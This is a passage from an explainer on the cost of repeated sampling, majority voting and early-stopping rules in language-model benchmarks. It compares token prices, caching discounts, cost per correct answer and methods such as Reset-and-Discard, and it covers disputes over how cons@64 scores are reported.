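| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2, $10 | $10 | $641 | $321 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10, $0.50 | $0.50 | $32 | $16 |

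The worked example's price of $10 per million output tokens is realistic. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs that much, and so does GPT-6 Sol, according to OpenAI.

These totals depend on the assumption of 5,000 output tokens. A model set to reason for ten times as long would cost nearly ten times as much. GPT-6 Astra can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response. A response of that length would cost $6.40, and the benchmark would cost about $81,000 if every attempt were that long. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also differ between models, so the same text can come to a different number of tokens. Anthropic says the tokenizer it introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 may produce up to 35% more tokens than the previous one.

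Sixty-four attempts are often more than an evaluator needs. In the earlier example of a 198-question benchmark, attempts beyond the eighth barely reduced the standard error. With Claude Fable 5.2, the first eight would cost $321 and the other 56 would cost $2,244.

### Prompt caching and batch discounts

All attempts at a question share the same input, and with prompt caching the provider processes it once and stores the result. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store a prompt for five minutes, or twice the normal price to store it for an hour. Reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price on most models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. On GPT-6 Astra, storing a prompt costs 1.25 times the input price and reading it back costs a tenth.

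Caching makes almost no difference to short exam questions. In the GPQA example, input is about 1% of the bill. It matters much more when each attempt has to read a long document. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 answers a question about a 100,000-token file 64 times, writing 2,000 tokens each time:

| | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | $51.20 | $5.12 | $56.32 |
| Caching | $2.26 | $5.12 | $7.38 |
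| Caching and batch discount | $1.13 | $2.56 | $3.69 |

The cached input costs $1.00 for the first attempt and $0.02 for each of the other 63. The first request has to store the file before the others can read it, so sending all 64 at once could lose much of the saving.

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a batch discount that halves the price of input and output tokens for requests that can wait. Benchmark runs are usually suitable, since nobody is waiting for an individual answer. Anthropic lets developers combine the batch and caching discounts, as in the last row of the table.

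An agent's task takes more input tokens than a single question, because each step normally includes the history of the earlier ones. In Anthropic's example, an hour-long coding session with Claude Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. It costs $0.58, including $0.08 for running the session, or about $0.43 if 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache. Five attempts would cost $2.90 without caching and $2.14 with it. The batch discount does not apply to these managed sessions.

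### What it costs to choose an answer

Counting votes costs almost nothing, and running a program against tests is usually cheap. OpenAI charges $0.03 for a 20-minute session in its smallest container, an isolated environment for running code, so a separate container for each of 12,672 programs would cost $380. Anthropic provides 1,550 free hours a month, then charges $0.05 per hour, with a five-minute minimum per run. If each of the 12,672 runs were billed as five minutes, they would total 1,056 hours, which is within the free allowance.

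Using a model to judge the attempts roughly doubles the cost if it reasons for as long as the model that wrote them. Comparing attempts in pairs tends to give better judgements than scoring them one at a time, but 64 attempts make 2,016 pairs, so comparing every pair could cost many times more than generating the attempts.

### Tokens and waiting time

Attempts do not depend on each other, so they can all run at once. Sixty-four attempts then use 64 times as many tokens as one but take little longer. If the time per attempt is spread evenly between one and three minutes, then on average a single attempt takes two minutes and the slowest of 64 takes just under three. Erol and colleagues note that majority voting can be very effective for someone who cares more about time than money.

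Running attempts in parallel requires a provider that accepts many requests at once. Balachandran and colleagues could make only two or three calls per minute to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that rate, five attempts at each of the 4,428 olympiad-level math problems in Omni-MATH would have taken more than five days. They completed only three attempts per problem.

A user can also pay for faster attempts. Anthropic's fast mode generates Claude Fable 5.2's output up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. For users who run repeated sampling on their own hardware, Brown and colleagues note that a server can process many attempts together and share the work on their common prompt, which makes each attempt cheaper than an ordinary chatbot request.

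### Token use varies between attempts

A reasoning model often uses very different numbers of tokens each time it answers the same question. Balachandran and colleagues measured the standard deviation of token use over five attempts at each question and found that it was often high even when all five answers were correct, particularly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They call this cost nondeterminism, because a user who asks the same question twice may pay quite different amounts.

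Variation in length matters less when there are many attempts, because long and short ones partly cancel out. If the standard deviation of the cost is half the mean, the cost of one attempt is uncertain by 50%, but the total for 64 attempts is uncertain by only about 6%. An evaluator can therefore budget fairly accurately after a small pilot run.

The pilot has to include hard questions, because reasoning models generally use more tokens on them and an extra attempt at them is most likely to be the first correct one. A system that keeps sampling only the unsolved questions will therefore use more tokens per attempt than the benchmark average. The extra reasoning may not help. On route problems of increasing size, token use levelled off while accuracy kept falling.

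Token use differs even more between models. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were within 3 points of each other in accuracy, but DeepSeek R1 used at least five times as many tokens. In the paper's appendix, the difference is tenfold.

A model that uses more tokens can still be cheaper if its price per token is low enough. On GPQA Diamond, o3-mini was about as accurate as o1 and used about twice as many tokens, but an answer from it cost about a seventh as much because its output price was $4.40 per million tokens and o1's was $60.

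### Cost per correct answer

To combine price and accuracy in one number, Erol and colleagues divide the expected cost of an attempt, C, by its probability of being correct, p:

cost per correct answer = C / p.

The cost-of-pass is the expected cost of sampling until the first correct answer. Independent attempts with success probability p take an average of 1/p tries, so the cost-of-pass is the cost per attempt divided by p, and it is infinite if p is zero. At $0.02 per attempt, the three invented questions cost 2.9, 6.7 and 20 cents per correct answer.

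Two ways of averaging this over a benchmark give different results. The mean of the three costs is 9.8 cents, which is the average price of sampling each question until the model answers it correctly. Dividing the average cost by the average accuracy gives 2 / 0.367, or 5.5 cents, which is the price per correct answer when the model tries each question once and some stay unsolved.

Erol and colleagues use the first average, so a single unsolvable question would make the result infinite. They avoid this by assuming that a human expert answers any question where the expert is cheaper than the model. For GPQA Diamond, they estimate that each question takes an expert 35 minutes at $100 an hour, or $58. With o1 and an expert available, the average cost per correct answer is $8.07. Nearly all of that is the expert's fee for the roughly 13% of questions that o1 failed in all eight attempts.

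### Why voting does not lower it

Erol and colleagues then tested whether majority voting makes correct answers cheaper. Using six conventional models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, they compared the lowest cost of solving each question with and without a vote over three or four attempts. Voting saved 0% on all six datasets, which ranged from two-digit addition to AIME 2024.

This result follows almost entirely from the definition. A vote over k attempts can be correct only if at least one of them is correct, and the chance of that is at most kp. The vote costs kC, so its cost per correct answer is at least kC / kp, which is C / p again. It equals C / p only when k is 1, because with more attempts there is always some chance that two are correct and one of them is redundant. On the invented questions, with random tie-breaking:

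| | One attempt | Vote over 3 | Vote over 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 2.9 cents | 7.3 cents | 11 cents |
| Question 2 | 6.7 cents | 18 cents | 23 cents |
| Question 3 | 20 cents | 86 cents | 240 cents |

The 0% saving also doesn't show how much more expensive voting is than a single attempt. The comparison always allows a single attempt, so the saving can't be negative.

The argument depends on k attempts costing k times as much as one, which caching can change. For the 100,000-token file, one uncached attempt costs $0.88 and five cached attempts cost $1.48. A vote over five would then lower the cost per correct answer if it made accuracy more than 1.7 times as high. This is possible, but only on a question that the model usually gets wrong and where its wrong answers rarely agree.

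This limit applies only to methods that repeat the same attempt. Having the model revise its own answer reduced the cost by 24.9% on GPQA Diamond but saved nothing on four of the other datasets. The most successful method, TALE-EP, prompts the model to estimate how many tokens it needs and then answer within that budget. It reduced the cost by two thirds on GSM8K and by half on GPQA Diamond.

### What cost per correct answer leaves out

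In this measure, the only cost of a wrong answer is the price of its tokens. To show how misleading this can be, Erol and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B give a random letter for each multiple-choice question. Its cost per correct answer on GPQA Diamond was $0.0002, far below that of any serious alternative, although its answers were useless.

Voting can be good value once errors have a price. Suppose a wrong answer costs L dollars, a vote over k attempts is correct with probability q, and a single attempt is correct with probability p. The vote adds (k − 1)C to the bill and saves L(q − p) on average, so it is worthwhile if

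L > (k − 1)C / (q − p).

On question 1, taking five votes instead of one costs an extra 8 cents and raises accuracy from 70% to 91%, so voting is worthwhile if an error costs more than 38 cents. On question 2, that threshold is about 60 cents. On question 3, the vote is less accurate than a single attempt, so it is never worthwhile. A wrong answer in medicine or engineering can easily cost far more than a dollar, so a higher cost per correct answer is a weak argument against voting in those fields.

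The other omission is the cost of recognising a correct answer. Sampling until the first success requires checking every attempt. If an expert paid $100 an hour needs six minutes per check, each attempt costs $10.02 instead of $0.02. Question 1 then costs about $14 per correct answer and question 3 about $100, so it might make as much sense to pay the expert to answer question 3 directly. Erol and colleagues acknowledge both omissions and suggest adding the costs of checking and of errors to C.

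### Several cheap attempts or one expensive one

Five attempts by a cheap model can cost less than one by an expensive model. Brown and colleagues compared three models on the 300 software issues of SWE-bench Lite, at 2024 prices and with the same software for navigating and editing code. The totals for one and 250 attempts by DeepSeek's model follow from its price of $0.0072 per attempt:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost | Cost per solved issue |
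|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 1 | 15.9% | $2.16 | $0.05 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 250 | 56% | $540 | $3.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 | $0.64 |

With five attempts, the cheap model solved more issues than either expensive model did with one, for less than a third of the price. But the five-attempt figure is coverage, which counts an issue as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's hidden tests, and a developer with a new issue would not have those tests. A selection method halfway between a random pick and the oracle would solve about 23% of the issues, slightly fewer than GPT-4o. The cheap model would probably still cost less per solved issue, unless choosing among its attempts were expensive.

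Votes across different models can be particularly poor value, because the expensive and the weak ones all answer every question. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 3,076 medical exam questions to twelve models. Each answered once at temperature 0, so this was not repeated sampling from one model:

| | Accuracy | Total cost | Cost per 1,000 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
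| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.8% | $0.84 | $0.32 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, the best single model | 88.3% | $5.92 | $2.18 |
| Vote of all twelve | 88.0% | $60.60 | $22.39 |

The vote cost 10.2 times as much as the best single model and scored 0.3 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Two specialised medical models, which a different provider served at high prices, made up 46% of the bill. The other ten models alone would still have cost 5.5 times as much as the best one.

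The best committee, chosen afterwards using the answer key, combined four models and reached 89.4% accuracy, 1.1 points more than Qwen 3.7 Plus alone, at 3.1 times the price. That gain is about 34 questions, so each additional correct answer cost roughly $0.37, compared with an average of $0.002 per correct answer from Qwen 3.7 Plus.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also found that small models are not always cheap. Qwen 3.5 9B used 17.6 million tokens on the questions, more than twice as many as Qwen 3.7 Plus. Its correct answers cost more than those of Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model that was slightly more accurate.

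New models can reduce costs faster than any choice of n. In tests by Erol and colleagues, o1 scored 72.5% on AIME 2024 at $0.52 per attempt. OpenAI released o3-mini less than two months after o1, and it scored 77.1% at about $0.02 per attempt. For the price of one o1 attempt, a user could run o3-mini more than 20 times. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the lowest cost per correct answer, with experts as a fallback, halved about every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024.

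Solving problems at the limit of what models can do is still expensive. On the benchmark of open Erdős problems described earlier, each model had a budget of $300 per problem, enough for six million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra. Astra solved two of the 68 problems. If it used the full budget on every problem, each solution cost $10,200, which may still be cheap for a result that mathematicians had been unable to find.

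### The price of one more percentage point

An average cost hides how expensive the last attempts are. Going from n attempts to 2n costs as much as all the attempts so far, so the price of a percentage point doubles with each doubling even if the gain stays the same. If the gain shrinks, the price rises faster. For the three invented questions, at $0.02 per attempt:

| Attempts per question | Extra cost | Coverage gained | Price per point | Vote accuracy gained | Price per point |
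|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 6 cents | 17.0 points | 0.4 cents | 0 | no gain |
| 2 to 4 | 12 cents | 16.2 points | 0.7 cents | 7.4 points | 1.6 cents |
| 4 to 8 | 24 cents | 13.9 points | 1.7 cents | 6.2 points | 3.9 cents |
| 8 to 16 | 48 cents | 10.0 points | 4.8 cents | 6.3 points | 7.7 cents |

Majority voting is no more accurate with two attempts than with one, and with 16 it is right about 56.5% of the time. Further attempts can add at most about 10 points, since its limit is 66.7%.

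On SWE-bench Lite, the first attempt by DeepSeek's model cost $0.14 per percentage point of coverage. Attempts two to five cost $0.63 per point, and attempts six to 250 cost about $20 per point. Between five and 250 attempts, each doubling raised coverage by nearly 5 points on average. At that rate, going from 125 to 250 attempts would cost almost $60 per point.

The number of runs needed for each extra point of coverage can rise more steeply on harder problems. In Epoch AI's GPT-5 runs on FrontierMath, the second run added 6 points of coverage, but the last 16 runs together added only one point.

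Repeated sampling soon becomes too expensive for methods that have to choose an answer without the answer key. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems. At $0.00015 per attempt, the price Erol and colleagues paid for the similar Llama-3.1-8B, the first 100 attempts at each problem would cost about $2 in total, and going on to 10,000 would cost another $190. Over that range, coverage rises by 15.5 points, at about $12 per point, while the most improved selection method gains 0.9 points in accuracy, at about $209 per point.

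Voting helps strong models even less. In Althoubi's experiment, a vote over eight attempts raised the accuracy of reasoning models on MATH-500 by 1.1 points. Over the benchmark's 500 problems, that means 3,500 extra attempts for five or six more correct answers, or about 640 per additional correct answer.

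## Comparing methods at equal cost and stopping early

Many methods that improve a model's answers also make it write far more text. For example, copies of the model debate each other, or the model criticises its own draft and tries again. These methods often beat a single attempt, but so does a majority vote that uses the same number of tokens. An attempt at one of the invented questions takes 2,000 tokens, so a method that uses 10,000 tokens per question should be compared with a vote over five attempts, which reaches 46.2% accuracy, rather than with a single attempt, which reaches 36.7%.

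### Voting against debate, revision and search

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, compared methods popular at the time, using models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They capped the budget at 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. Voting used all 20 queries for independent attempts. In multi-agent debate, six copies of the model answered, read each other's answers and answered again, for three rounds, which took 18 queries. In Reflexion, the model made up to ten attempts and criticised its own work between them, which took up to 19 queries.

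Voting generally performed best on four of the five datasets, which covered mathematics and common sense. It did about as well as the other methods on the fifth, HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles. Reflexion consistently performed worst.

The first round of debate is a vote over six attempts. After that the copies influence each other, and Wang, Jain and colleagues found that their answers became less varied with every round, which may make the group more likely to settle on a wrong answer. Later rounds also use more tokens, because every copy reads the earlier discussion. Counting queries therefore understates the cost of debate, and tokens or money are better measures.

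One method, Tree of Thoughts, did beat voting at equal cost. It has the model propose several next steps, judge which look promising and continue only from those. In the Game of 24, where the player has to make 24 from four numbers, GPT-4 did far better with Tree of Thoughts than with voting, whose accuracy levelled off early. With GPT-3.5, voting did better, so Tree of Thoughts seems to need a model that can judge its own partial solutions.

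Voting also did well with early reasoning models. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2025) compared it with repeated revision, merging several answers into one, and best-of-n where the model rated its own attempts. For two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, almost every alternative did worse than voting. Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model, sometimes gained more from the alternatives. The methods that used the most compute were run only once, so small differences are weak evidence.

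*Probabilistic Optimality for Inference-time Scaling* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five mathematics benchmarks. The main results cover three of the models at budgets of 8 and 64 attempts, for a total of 30 comparisons. Voting beat repeated rethinking in 22 of them, mostly at similar token counts, tied in four, and lost in four, three of those by a single problem. But best-of-n with a reward model built for mathematics beat voting in 25 of the 30.

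That second result is less decisive than it looks. The token counts for voting and best-of-n are identical, so they leave out the reward model's computation. The voting baseline also seems weak. A vote over 64 attempts by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 60% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek's report gives 83.3%, possibly because DeepSeek allowed longer attempts.

With other reward models, voting can still come out ahead. Komiyama and colleagues drew five attempts by GPT-OSS-20B at each AIME 2025 problem and selected an answer in several ways:

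| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random pick | 76.3% |
| Best of three reward models | 80.0% |
| Language model judging attempts in a tournament | 82.9% |
| Majority vote | 85.4% |
| Oracle | 91.0% |

Each figure has a margin of error of one to three points, so the vote's lead over the tournament is uncertain. But the vote also used less compute, since it needed no second model. None of these tests covers the strongest current models or large teams of agents, so they do not show whether such teams beat voting at equal compute.

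### Many attempts by a small model or a few by a large one

The compute needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the model's parameter count, so one attempt by a model with 34 billion parameters takes about as much compute as five by a model with 7 billion. *Inference Scaling Laws* compared models of these two sizes from the Llemma family, which specialises in mathematics. At equal compute, the small model was more accurate until it had made about 128 attempts per problem. Its accuracy then levelled off and the large model overtook it.

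The modal ceiling predicts this. With a small budget, the small model gains more because it can generate five times as many answers to vote on. As the budget grows, each model approaches its own ceiling, and the larger model's is usually higher. A better search method can change the budget at which the larger model overtakes the smaller one. With a reward model selecting which partial solutions to continue, the small Llemma model matched the large one with about half the compute.

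Users of a paid service care about price rather than compute. At the prices that *More Bang for the Buck* quotes from Groq, a company that hosts open models, Llama-3.3-70B costs about 12 times as much per input token as Llama-3.1-8B and about 10 times as much per output token. If their attempts are about equally long, five by the small model cost about half as much as one by the large one. The table gives the share of questions solved when each model stops working on a question as soon as it gets it right:

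| | 8B model, budget of five attempts per question | 70B model, budget of one |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99.0% | 93.2% |
| HumanEval | 88.2% | 85.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 87.0% | 71.8% |

The small model's apparent advantage rests on coverage scores, which a user can reach only with a verifier that recognises every correct answer. The large model's scores need no verifier. Lucky guesses also raise the small model's coverage on MMLU-Pro, because its questions are multiple choice.

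Extra attempts do not always make up for weaker training. Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B up to 256 attempts per question, and it was still less accurate than a version of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B was efficient only at very small inference budgets.

### More attempts or longer reasoning

A reasoning model can also use extra tokens on one longer attempt. On the invented questions, 10,000 tokens are enough for either a vote over five attempts or one attempt five times as long. The vote raises accuracy from 36.7% to 46.2%, so the longer attempt is better if its accuracy is above 46.2%. With 4,000 tokens, any improvement over 36.7% makes the longer attempt better, because a vote over two attempts is no more accurate than a single attempt.

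Longer reasoning can also change which answer the model gives most often. On question 3, more votes only make the common mistake more certain to win, whereas more reasoning might correct it.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested the value of reasoning by cutting it short and making the model answer at once. Accuracy fell sharply, and severe cuts reduced it to the level of conventional models. But when they drew 100 attempts at each MATH problem and grouped them by length, the shorter attempts were more often correct on the hardest problems. Both findings can hold because a model tends to write more when it has trouble solving a problem, so a long attempt can be a sign of a likely wrong answer even though stopping it early would not have helped.

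Raising the token limit also has diminishing returns. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath runs, described earlier, a limit ten times as high raised GPT-5's score by only 4 points, less than the 6 points of coverage that a second run added. But a user would need the answer key to get all 6. It therefore makes sense to lengthen the reasoning until single-attempt accuracy levels off and only then sample more answers for a vote, unless speed matters more, since separate attempts can run at the same time.

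### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025, a comparison between a 64-attempt vote and a single-attempt score led to a public dispute. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) announced that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, a competition held a week earlier, and labelled the result cons@64. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives the scores behind the dispute:

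| | One attempt | Vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not shown |

xAI presented its models as better than OpenAI's on this test. With one attempt each, o3-mini was ahead of both. OpenAI objected that xAI had left out o3-mini's own cons@64 score, according to Inside Telecom's *xAI’s Grok 3 Sparks Debate Over AI Benchmarks*.

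Voting alone can produce a gain about as large as Grok 3's 16 points, and Grok 3's vote used roughly 64 times as many tokens as a single answer. On the same 30 problems, Komiyama and colleagues estimated a modal ceiling of 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, about 14 points above the 76.3% that a random pick scored in their comparison. This doesn't mean Grok 3 is a weak model. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini on AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench in its usual mode, without the extra compute.

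Similar problems arose before and after. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, its FrontierMath chart had a dark bar at about 7% and a lighter one reaching 25%. *o3*, a forum post from the time, assumes that the dark bar was a single attempt and notes that OpenAI did not explain the lighter one. In July 2025, Scientific American reported that Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4%, against 26.9% and 24.9% for rival models. Heavy runs several agents on a question, and its subscription cost $300 a month, while the regular version cost $30.

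Some recent announcements are clearer. Google's results for Gemini 3.5 Flash exclude majority voting from single-attempt scores. According to *The table was honest* (2026), an unsigned blog post from Onyx Digital Intelligence, xAI's table for Grok 4.6 lists the best available score for each rival, and rivals lead on seven of the ten benchmarks. Using the best available scores favors the rivals, but scores collected from different places may come from different numbers of attempts.

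For a fair comparison, a report should state:

- the number of attempts per question, and how many runs the final score averages
- the selection rule, such as a vote, a reward model or an oracle, and how it treats ties and unreadable answers
- the temperature, along with the reasoning setting and length limit
- the average number of tokens per question, including the input and any tokens that a judge or reward model uses
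- the price per question and its date, because prices change quickly

The label cons@64 covers only the number of attempts and the basic selection rule.

### Stopping a vote early

A fixed number of votes wastes tokens on questions where the model nearly always gives the same answer. Adaptive sampling instead draws one attempt at a time and stops when another answer is unlikely to overtake the leader. The version that Komiyama and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026 works as follows:

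1. Draw an attempt and add its answer to the count.
2. Simulate 1,000 answer distributions that could plausibly have produced the counts so far, leaving a little room for answers that have not yet appeared.
3. Let P be the share of these distributions in which the current leader is the most probable answer.
4. Calculate the Bayes factor, a measure of the evidence for the leader, as s × P / (1 − P), where s is the number of different answers so far.
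5. Stop if the Bayes factor reaches a chosen threshold or the number of attempts reaches a maximum. Otherwise draw again.

With the settings from their experiments, the worked example gives approximately these values:

| Answers so far | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| Question 1: A | 14 |
| Question 1: A, A | 37 |
| Question 1: A, A, A | 89 |
| Question 2: A, D, A, G, B | 3 |
| Question 3: B, A, B, B, D | 7 |

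With a threshold of 50, sampling would stop after three attempts at question 1 and continue on the other two.

For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, adaptive sampling with an average of three attempts per question was as accurate as fixed sampling with ten, and an average of about ten was as accurate as a fixed 100. The percentage saving in tokens was smaller than the saving in attempts, because the rule stops early mostly on easy questions, where attempts are short.

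Drawing one attempt at a time is slow because each has to finish before the next can start. A compromise called early-stopping self-consistency draws attempts in small groups and stops when all the answers in a group agree.

Stopping early saves tokens but does not raise the modal ceiling. Komiyama and colleagues prove that, as the threshold and the maximum grow, their rule returns the modal answer with probability 1, whether or not it is correct. On question 3, the first three attempts all give the common mistake 21.6% of the time and all give the correct answer 0.1% of the time. The rule would stop in both cases and treat the two answers as equally certain. Bahuguna's stopping rules, described earlier, failed to improve accuracy for the same reason.

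### Stopping when a reward model is satisfied

OptScale, the method that Wang, Wang and colleagues propose, decides when to stop from reward-model scores instead of votes. Let F be the probability that an attempt scores below a chosen quality threshold. All N attempts fall short with probability F^N, so the chance that at least one reaches the threshold is α or higher if

N ≥ log(1 − α) / log F.

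For a 90% chance of at least one success, two attempts are enough if F is 30%, and seven if F is 70%. If F is 99%, it would take 230 attempts, so the system stops at its maximum number of attempts instead.

The system does not know F in advance. It first draws about a third of the maximum number of attempts, fits a bell curve to their scores and updates the estimate as more arrive. A second version also trains a small model to predict the scores from the question. With a maximum of 64 attempts, this trained version gave the following results, with average tokens per question:

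| Model and benchmark | Reward-model best-of-64 | OptScale | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 94.0%, 174,693 | 94.6%, 76,284 | 56% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 80.0%, 637,293 | 80.0%, 343,491 | 46% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7%, 721,405 | 70.0%, 516,346 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 13.3%, 386,783 | 13.3%, 386,668 | 0% |

The untrained version also scored 94.6% in the first row and saved 37% of the tokens. The accuracy gains amount to only three problems out of 500 in the first row and one out of 30 in the third. In the last row, few attempts scored high enough on the reward model, so the system drew almost the maximum number of samples.

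Lowering the maximum number of samples can save more tokens than adding a stopping rule. On MATH-500, best-of-8 with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 94.8% using 22,135 tokens per question, less than a third of what OptScale used with a maximum of 64 samples. With a maximum of eight, the untrained version of OptScale also scored 94.8%, using 11,354 tokens.

OptScale has the same weakness as any reward-model best-of-n. A wrong attempt with a high score can end the search.

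### Moving attempts between questions

When a verifier can check every answer, the system can also choose which question to try next. *Reset-and-Discard (ReD) Improves Coverage at every Budget under Inference Power-Law Scaling* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a simple rule for this. The system tries each question once, discards the ones it has solved, and retries the rest in turn until the budget runs out.

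The rule works because a failure is evidence that a question is hard. In the earlier beta-distribution example, a first attempt succeeds a third of the time, but an attempt after one failure succeeds only a fifth of the time. An attempt at a new question is therefore always more likely to succeed than a retry. Meir and colleagues prove that this holds for any mix of difficulties.

The alternative in the experiments is to keep trying each question until the model solves it. With an unlimited supply of questions from the beta example, 10,000 attempts used this way would solve only about 72 questions, because a few very hard ones would take most of the budget. One attempt at each of 10,000 questions would solve about 3,333.

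*More Bang for the Buck*, another version of the paper, gives these results for Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K:

| Budget per question | Solve each question before moving on | Reset-and-Discard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 33.6% | 81.3% |
| 2 attempts | 66.7% | 98.1% |
| 3 attempts | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| 5 attempts | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The large difference in the first row is due more to the alternative's poor performance than to Reset-and-Discard. Most evaluators already try every question the same number of times, and one attempt at each would also solve 81.3%. Reset-and-Discard uses fewer attempts than that practice because it drops solved questions. On the three invented questions, dropping each one once the model solves it reduces the total from 15 attempts (five each) to an average of 8.3, with the same coverage of 74.6%.

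The paper also charts the cost of models of different sizes on HumanEval and finds the small one cheapest, but the comparison is unequal because only the small model uses Reset-and-Discard there.

Showing the model its last answer and saying it was wrong did not substantially improve the results. With a budget of two attempts per question, this feedback reduced the 8B model's coverage on GSM8K from 98.2% to 94.2% and raised the 70B model's from 97.0% to 97.5%.

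Verifier errors do more damage, because the system never returns to a question after accepting a wrong answer. With a verifier that accepted 8% of wrong answers and rejected 15% of correct ones, the 8B model's final coverage on GSM8K fell from 99.0% to 94.4%. The order of attempts did not affect this figure. Reset-and-Discard reaches a given coverage sooner, but it cannot solve questions that the model would never get right.

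An evaluator who stops sampling a question once the model solves it can still measure coverage, but not the majority vote or the all-n-correct rate, because both depend on what the model would have answered after its first success.
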